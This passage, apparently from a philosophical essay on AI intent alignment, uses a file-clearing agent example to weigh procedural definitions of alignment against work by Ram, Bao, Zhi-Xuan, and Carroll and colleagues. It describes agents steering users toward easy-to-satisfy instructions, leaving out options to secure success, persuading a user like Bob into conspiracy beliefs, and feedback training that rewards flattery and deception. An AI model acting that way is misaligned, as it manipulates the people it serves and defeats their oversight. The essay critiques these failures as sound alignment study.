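Convention can't be evidence of what the researcher wants on points she hasn't settled. But people often have a more general wish that gaps be filled in the usual way, and she may want the agent to do that. Someone who orders "sandwiches for twenty" from a caterer hasn't thought about the fillings but expects the normal mixture, and would have good reason to complain if all twenty were sardine. The researcher probably feels this way about the planning document. If so, an agent that applies the team's rule is doing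 what she wants, even though she never had a view about that document.

She doesn't feel this way about the logs, because she would want to decide what happens to them herself. If the agent deletes them under a two-year retention rule, it may be able to justify this to her manager, but it has still aimed at something other than her intent. It should at least tell her that it applied the retention rule, rather than say she asked for the deletion.

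## Settling the target jointly, and defining alignment by procedure

The researcher wants to decide about the 2024 logs herself, but she may need help. She doesn't know whether any program can still read them or what a year of cheap storage would cost, and the agent can find this out in seconds. Suppose they talk it over. The agent describes two options, she dislikes both, it suggests another, and after ten minutes she knows what she wants. Her intention didn't exist when the conversation started, and the agent helped form it.

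People who design AI systems often plan for conversations like this. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 interactive systems, nearly all of which they found by searching research on human-computer interaction published between January 2016 and August 2026. They coded how each system treats the user's intent on six facets:

| Facet | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| Grain | Whether the user specifies an outcome, an operation or a physical movement |
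| Gap | What the design assumes about details the user hasn't specified |
| Commitment | Whether the system treats the wish as a mere desire or as a settled intention |
| Explicitness | Whether the user states the intent or the system infers it |
| Provenance | Whether the user, the system or both determine the intent |
| Temporal scope | Whether the intent lasts for one turn, fades or persists |

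The gaps are of the three kinds that separate the order of deletion (underconstrained), the recordings (underexpressed) and the logs (indeterminate).

Systems for undecided users often show them things to react to. StoryEnsemble, a design tool, generates characters, problems and solutions from very little input, and whatever the user selects becomes the starting point for the next stage. Other systems ask open-ended questions, as CASEbot does until a vague question about health has become a plan for a self-experiment. VIVID also generates options, but for users who already have an intention. It shows an instructor four dialogues, and the instructor is supposed to recognise the one closest to what they had in mind.

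Joint authorship of the intent was more common than authorship by the user or the system alone. But the systems seldom record who contributed what, and hardly any distinguish a tentative wish from a commitment. Most would presumably treat "I suppose we could delete the logs" exactly like "Delete the logs." Ram and colleagues could only describe how a system might draw that distinction, without examples from the review.

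The review is good evidence of what designers assume, but not of how often users are undecided, because Ram and colleagues coded the assumptions behind each design and had no access to users' minds. They also chose systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, where people expect to discover what they want along the way, whereas someone who tells an agent to clear out a drive usually doesn't.

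### Different options, different intentions

When an undecided user picks from a list, the result depends on the list. Ram and colleagues write, "A different candidate set would have produced a different intent."

Suppose the agent offers to delete the logs or move them to cheap storage for $10 a month. The researcher doesn't like destroying the only copy of anything, so she pays for the storage. The agent then asks about the raw data from 2023, and since she has just decided that raw data is worth paying for, she stores that too. Suppose instead that the agent had offered to delete the logs or compress them into a summary. She chooses the summary, which seems a sensible compromise, and then makes the same choice for the 2023 data. By Friday she has either two years of complete records and a monthly bill, or two summaries and no bill. Either way, she would sincerely say it was what she wanted,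 and the agent hasn't lied to her or pressured her.

The recordings are different. She ends up keeping them whatever order the questions come in, and if the agent offered only to delete or compress them, she would refuse both. This suggests a rough test for whether a user already had a wish. A user who did tends to object when the list of options leaves it out, while a user who didn't can settle on something from the list. The test is rough because people often put up with what is on offer, and some interfaces give them no way to ask for anything else.

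Path dependence of this kind means that "what she would want if we talked it through" may not pick out one answer, because there are many ways to talk it through. The path dependence isn't a defect in itself. Someone who hires a different architect will probably end up wanting a different house. Williams's mind-making, in which Alpha settles a question by acting, is a one-person version of this.

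### Defining alignment by how open points get settled

One response is to define alignment by how the researcher and the agent arrived at the result, rather than by whether it matches an intention she had beforehand. On this procedural definition, the agent is aligned on an open point if it settles that point in the right way. Proposals differ on what the right way is, and some are less procedural than they appear.

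Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the assistance game in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In this game, a human and a robot share a reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The robot gives each possible reward function a probability, updates these probabilities as it watches the human, and chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward. It will ask questions without being programmed to, whenever the answer is likely to improve its later choices enough to justify asking.

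An agent built this way would do well with the recordings. The logs cause trouble because the game assumes that the researcher already has an answer. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on whether she wants them kept or deleted, and assumes that she reports her wish correctly 95% of the time. On Monday she says "keep", and the odds become 19 to 1 in favour of keeping. On Tuesday she sees the storage bill and says "delete", and the odds return to even. The agent is as uncertain as it was at the start because it has treated her answers as conflicting reports of a single fact. But she made a decision on Monday and changed it on Tuesday, and her current instruction is clear. A designer could let the reward function change over time, but would then have to choose which version counts.

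Rohin Shah describes intent alignment as something like a generalisation of the assistance game. A system that is trying to help someone has its own reason to form beliefs about what they care about and to look for evidence to refine them. Shah hopes that such a system would behave as well as the robot in the game without needing the game's modelling assumptions, such as that the human has a fixed reward function and knows it. Christiano's 2018 post, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, relies on a similar idea when it includes H's wishes about being asked among the things an aligned system tries to satisfy.

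Dropping the fixed reward function helps in the case of the logs, because the researcher can care about things without having decided what to do with the logs. She cares about space and her colleague's old analysis, and the agent can be right or wrong about how much each matters to her. An agent motivated to help would find out, show her how her choice would affect both, and let her decide.

But the motive doesn't supply a standard for doing this well. Christiano leaves that to H's own preferences, and these can have gaps too. Someone who has never worked with an agent may have no view on whether it should recommend one option or just list them all. On the de dicto reply, the agent can still count as trying to do what she wants, but the reply doesn't settle whether it should recommend or list.

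Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, put a procedure into a formula. They argue that most tests of AI models reward a confident single reply, and so overlook failures where the model should have asked a question or proposed an alternative. In a pilot with 91 difficult prompts and four models, they found that only 13.7% of the 364 responses dealt properly with the conflict or ambiguity in the prompt. Under what they call "interactive and negotiable alignment", a model treats a conflict of values as a negotiation and asks instead of guessing. It maximises

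E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) + β I(UserIntent; aₜ) ].

Here R is the reward for taking action a in situation s, γ makes later rewards count for less, and β sets the weight on the information gain, I. This last term rewards actions, such as questions, that reduce the model's uncertainty about the user's "true intent".

Despite the talk of negotiation, the formula describes a search for something that already exists. A clear answer removes about 0.88 bits of uncertainty if the agent is 70% confident about the recordings, and a full bit if it gives even odds on the logs. The agent therefore gets a larger bonus for asking about the logs, even though it has nothing to discover there.

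Worse, if the agent can change what she wants, the same term can reward it for persuading her. Suppose the agent tosses a coin, argues for deletion on heads and for keeping on tails, and always convinces her. Her eventual intent and the agent's action then share one bit of information, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Bao and colleagues clearly don't want this. They regard the formula as only one way to model the interaction, and say that evaluation should focus mainly on the quality of the process, including whether clarification reduces risk without getting in the user's way. The formula doesn't include this procedural standard.

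In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and co-authors (2024) reject preferences as the target of alignment. They think an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, as negotiated by the people it affects. Their description of a good assistant fits the logs well. When someone faces a hard choice, the assistant helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better, and stays neutral about what they should decide. Where people haven't agreed on a norm, the system can follow one they would hypothetically agree to. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors consider this generally necessary because real agreements are incomplete.

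This comes closest to a procedural definition that could work for the logs, since people can agree on how to decide something without agreeing on what to decide. The researcher, her manager and the colleague who ran the old analysis might want different things done with the logs but could still accept a rule such as "tell whoever made the data, wait a week, and then let the person in charge choose". Zhi-Xuan and co-authors expect agreeing on norms to be much easier than agreeing on a ranking of every outcome, and this seems right.

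However, an agent that follows the rule isn't simply trying to do what its principal, the researcher, wants. The rule gives the colleague a week's notice even if the researcher would rather not wait. Hypothetical agreement can also be indeterminate. The same three people might settle on one week if the manager spoke first and on a month if the colleague did, and there may be no fact about which of these they "would" agree to.

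### A target that the system helps to write

The main objection is that an agent that helps define success can ensure that it succeeds. Suppose its developer has trained it to free as much space as possible. It describes the logs as 400 GB of files that nobody has opened for two years, the researcher says yes, and it deletes them. An agent that is bad at compressing files could likewise leave compression out of the options it offers her. If alignment only requires the result to match the intention she ends up with, both agents are aligned, and so is any agent that is persuasive enough.

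Designers can create this incentive without meaning to. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors consider a system that earns a reward R(s, c) for reaching situation s in context c, such as an instruction. If the system adds up its rewards over many instructions, it has an incentive to steer the user towards instructions that are easier to satisfy.

A benchmark can do the same. In Zhang and colleagues' Drift-Bench++, an agent's question can prompt a simulated user to change her mind. Asking the shopper about sizes might lead her to drop her size requirement, and then more pairs of jeans would count as a success. The agent can't control how she changes her mind, but its success rate would be the same whether it asked to learn what she wanted or in the hope that she would relax her requirements.

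Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model for studying the problem. In the usual models of AI decision-making, one reward function scores everything the system does. In theirs, the person is in some cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function R_θ. What the system does can change the person as well as the world, so the model includes a probability

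T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

of ending up in situation s′ and cognitive state θ′ after the system takes action a. The same action can then get different scores from different states of the same person, and somebody has to choose whose scores count.

In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them, and wouldn't want the system to show them to him even if he came to believe in them. But if the system does show him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see more. He scores this content at −100 in his original state and at +100 once the system has influenced him. If leaving him alone scores 0, then showing him conspiracies for T rounds, with each round scored by Bob as he is at that moment, gives a total of

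−100 + 100(T − 1),

which is positive from three rounds onwards. Other ways of scoring lead to other policies:

| Whose scores count | What the best policy does |
| --- | --- |
| Bob's at each moment | Makes him a conspiracy theorist if there are at least three rounds |
| Bob's at the end | Makes him one even if there is only one round |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
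| Both versions of Bob, each with a veto | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues call the veto "unambiguous desirability". A policy passes only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. They compare eight objectives in all and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also observe that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome, such as one about a child who dreads swimming lessons but would come to love swimming. So the mathematics alone isn't enough to tell good influence from bad.

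Bob starts with a definite wish, and a system that goes by his initial scores will protect it. The objection is harder to answer in the researcher's case because she has no initial scores for the logs, so an agent that talks her into deleting them doesn't override any earlier wish about them.

### Conditions on the exchange

Defenders of joint settlement can reply that how an intention forms matters, as well as whether the agent fulfils it. Architects help clients discover what sort of house they want, but they can still fail, for example by ignoring the budget or proposing only houses that are quick to draw. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to help somebody who is changing.

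The least controversial condition is that the agent must respect whatever the user has already settled. If the researcher still means to keep her promise, a conversation that ends with the agent deleting the recordings has gone wrong, even if she cheerfully said yes. This condition brings back a fixed target, the determinate part of the instruction, but a procedural definition was needed only for the indeterminate part.

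This becomes more complicated when people revise what they have settled. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food. She can't change her mind if the assistant always holds her to the first instruction. But if it always follows the latest one and is rewarded for satisfying her, it has an incentive to weaken her commitment to the first.

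A ban on steering has the opposite problem, because it can easily be too strict. Carroll and colleagues count a system as influencing someone when the person's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. By this standard, any question that leads the researcher to make up her mind about the logs is influence, since she would not have thought about them otherwise.

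The veto is also too strict. Doing nothing leaves the logs in place, which is worth 10 points to a researcher who puts the record first. Suppose the agent asks a fair question, and there is a 50% chance that she will decide to delete the logs. Asking is then worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5 points by the record-first scores, so the record-first version of her vetoes the question. Her wish to make the decision herself might outweigh the loss, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express wishes about being influenced.

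A more workable condition is that the agent would have offered the same options in the same words even if the other answer had been easier or more profitable for it. The agent from the company that bills for storage probably wouldn't meet this condition. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors suggest a way to build this neutrality into a system, based on Elliott Thornley's work on AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Given a particular sequence of instructions, the system would have complete preferences and do each job as well as it could. It would have only preferential gaps between outcomes that belong to different sequences, so it would have no reliable tendency to bring about one instruction rather than another. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

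This condition can hold even if there is no fact about what the researcher wanted done with the logs. It doesn't remove path dependence, since two neutral agents could still offer her different lists. An agent with nothing to gain can also influence her by accident, because the wording of a question can matter most when a preference is unresolved. For an important decision, the agent could describe the options again with the opposite framing. If she agrees to free up 400 GB but then hesitates over losing the only copy of the data, she hasn't decided yet.

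Disclosure addresses a different danger. Ram and colleagues warn of "induced" intents, where people who repeatedly accept a system's suggestions come to believe that the ideas were their own. CoExploreDS, a design tool, is one of the few systems in their review that records whether an idea came from the user or the system, and it does so for each part of the plan. An agent could do the same in its report: "You asked me to clear out old files. I suggested compressing the logs and you agreed. I chose the format." Whether these statements are true doesn't depend on what the user wanted beforehand.

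Ram and colleagues also suggest that such a record could help assign responsibility for an intent to whoever introduced it. That seems too simple. When the agent introduces the idea of compressing the logs, the decision is still the researcher's if she thinks about it and agrees, but not if the agent compresses them by default and never mentions it. Disclosure also offers little protection against persuasion that works, since Bob could know exactly how he became a conspiracy theorist and be grateful for it.

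Reversibility gives the user time to change her mind, and it is most useful when she isn't very committed. Ram and colleagues suggest that an agent might preview an action when the user's commitment is weak and carry it out when the commitment is strong. If the researcher says "I suppose we could delete the logs", the agent can get her approval for the cost of a month's rented storage, move the logs there, and ask again before deleting anything. But undoing an action doesn't undo its effect on the user's state of mind. The system could stop showing Bob conspiracy theories at any time, but once he believes them he won't ask it to.

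Later endorsement is the weakest condition when used alone. It amounts to using the scores Bob gives at the end, which reward the system for influencing him even when there is only one round. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard chatbot training on human feedback, in which people judge replies after the model writes them. They think this helps explain why chatbots flatter and sometimes deceive the people who rate them.

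The researcher's endorsement would count for more if she knew how the conversation had gone, including which options the agent left out and why. Asking what she would say with that knowledge brings back the idealized user, but gives that user an easier question. She doesn't have to choose between keeping the logs and deleting them, where an idealized version of the researcher might choose either. She only has to reject outcomes reached through an unfair conversation, and she could accept either outcome if the agent reached it fairly. Somebody still has to decide how much she needs to know, but that is a smaller decision than choosing which version of her should always have the final say.

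So an agent can fail these conditions in many ways, none of which depends on what the researcher wanted done with the logs before anyone asked her. But they do depend on a standard for what makes a conversation fair. If she has views about how she likes to make decisions, the agent can follow those, and the procedural definition becomes ordinary intent alignment whose target is her wish about procedure. If she has no such views, the standard has to come from elsewhere, such as the negotiated norms that Zhi-Xuan and co-authors have in mind. The agent is then aligned partly with her and partly with whoever agreed on the norms.

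The user and the agent can't settle the standard together as they did the target. The agent would then be helping to write the rules for judging whether it had helped fairly with the target. A persuasive agent could pass that test too, so at some point the standard has to be one that the agent didn't shape.

A procedural definition also means that an outsider checking for alignment needs the conversation itself, including some record of who suggested what. Looking at the drive on Friday isn't enough, because an aligned agent and a manipulative one could each have left either complete records in paid storage or a pair of summaries. Few of the systems that Ram and colleagues reviewed keep a record of who suggested what.
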